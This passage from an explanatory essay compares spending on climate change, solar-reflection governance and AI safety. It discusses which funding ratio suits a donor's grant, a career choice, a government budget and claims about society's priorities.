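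Even at $50 million, the field receives about one dollar for every 41,000 of climate finance, so a dollar spent there could beat the average climate dollar even if the field's *k* were a tiny fraction of climate's. But reflecting sunlight could also do harm. If a large programme stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise very quickly. 80,000 Hours advises against careers in this area, partly for that reason. Segall and Margetts reply that the main source 80,000 Hours cites considers the danger overstated, and that they want research and rules, not deployment. If the critics are right, the field's *k* could be negative, in which case a small budget would be a good thing.

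### Which basis for which decision

A donor choosing her next grant needs to know how much money goes to the specific work she might fund. A grant of $1 million would increase the money for stabilisation governance by at least 7%, but AI safety grants by less than 0.2%. Comparing donations in the two fields is a reasonable start, but she should then estimate what her grant would achieve, as a short post on the forum page *Cause prioritization* recommends. Its writer thinks neglectedness may help when scanning thousands of problems, but is otherwise only weak evidence of how much good extra money would do.

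Direct estimates can easily go wrong too. Segall and Margetts calculate that $100 million for stabilisation governance would match GiveWell's best charities if it saved 20,000 to 33,000 years of healthy life, assuming those charities spend $3,000 to $5,000 per healthy year saved. That looks more like the usual cost of saving a whole life. If so, the $100 million would probably have to save tens of times more healthy years to match them. Still, other people can check and correct an estimate like this, whereas a ratio of budgets includes no estimate of results to check.

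Someone choosing a career should look at a broader field. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in reply to Linsefors and Amber Dawn that a person can usefully prepare to work on a problem for 10 or 20 years, but the best solution will probably change in that time.

For a government research budget, the natural comparison is between public spending on each side. The ratio of 76 instead compares governments' energy research with private gifts to AI safety. The British and American institutes together had about $99 million in 2025, which gives a ratio of more than 400. That ratio is too high because the $99 million leaves out other countries and research councils. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how the field's research directions arose, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If that was still true in 2025 on a comparable definition, the ratio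 of public spending was below 76.

Governments also need to consider what companies will pay for anyway. The IEA suggests that public money could temporarily support large energy projects if private investors are moving to AI, which received almost 30% of all venture capital in 2025. A government may not need to spend much to get AI safeguards into use, because it can require developers to install and pay for them. It has more reason to fund safety research that developers would keep secret or wouldn't do at all.

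Claims about society's priorities need either total spending or only the money people spend because of the risk, depending on the claim. "The world spends about 800 times as much on climate change as on AI safety" fairly describes how much the world does about each, provided the speaker adds that most of the climate money buys useful equipment and that the AI figure omits several large developers. The ratio is poor evidence of how much people care, because many buyers of that equipment have other motives. Gifts are better evidence, but only of the concern of people rich enough to give on that scale.

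Changes in the ratio can also mislead. The ratio of climate finance to AI safety grants is expected to fall from 3,600 to 1,100 in a single year, but Manifund's digest suggests that this does not reflect a sudden rise in public concern about AI. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and AI's growing prominence has so far brought in few large new donors.
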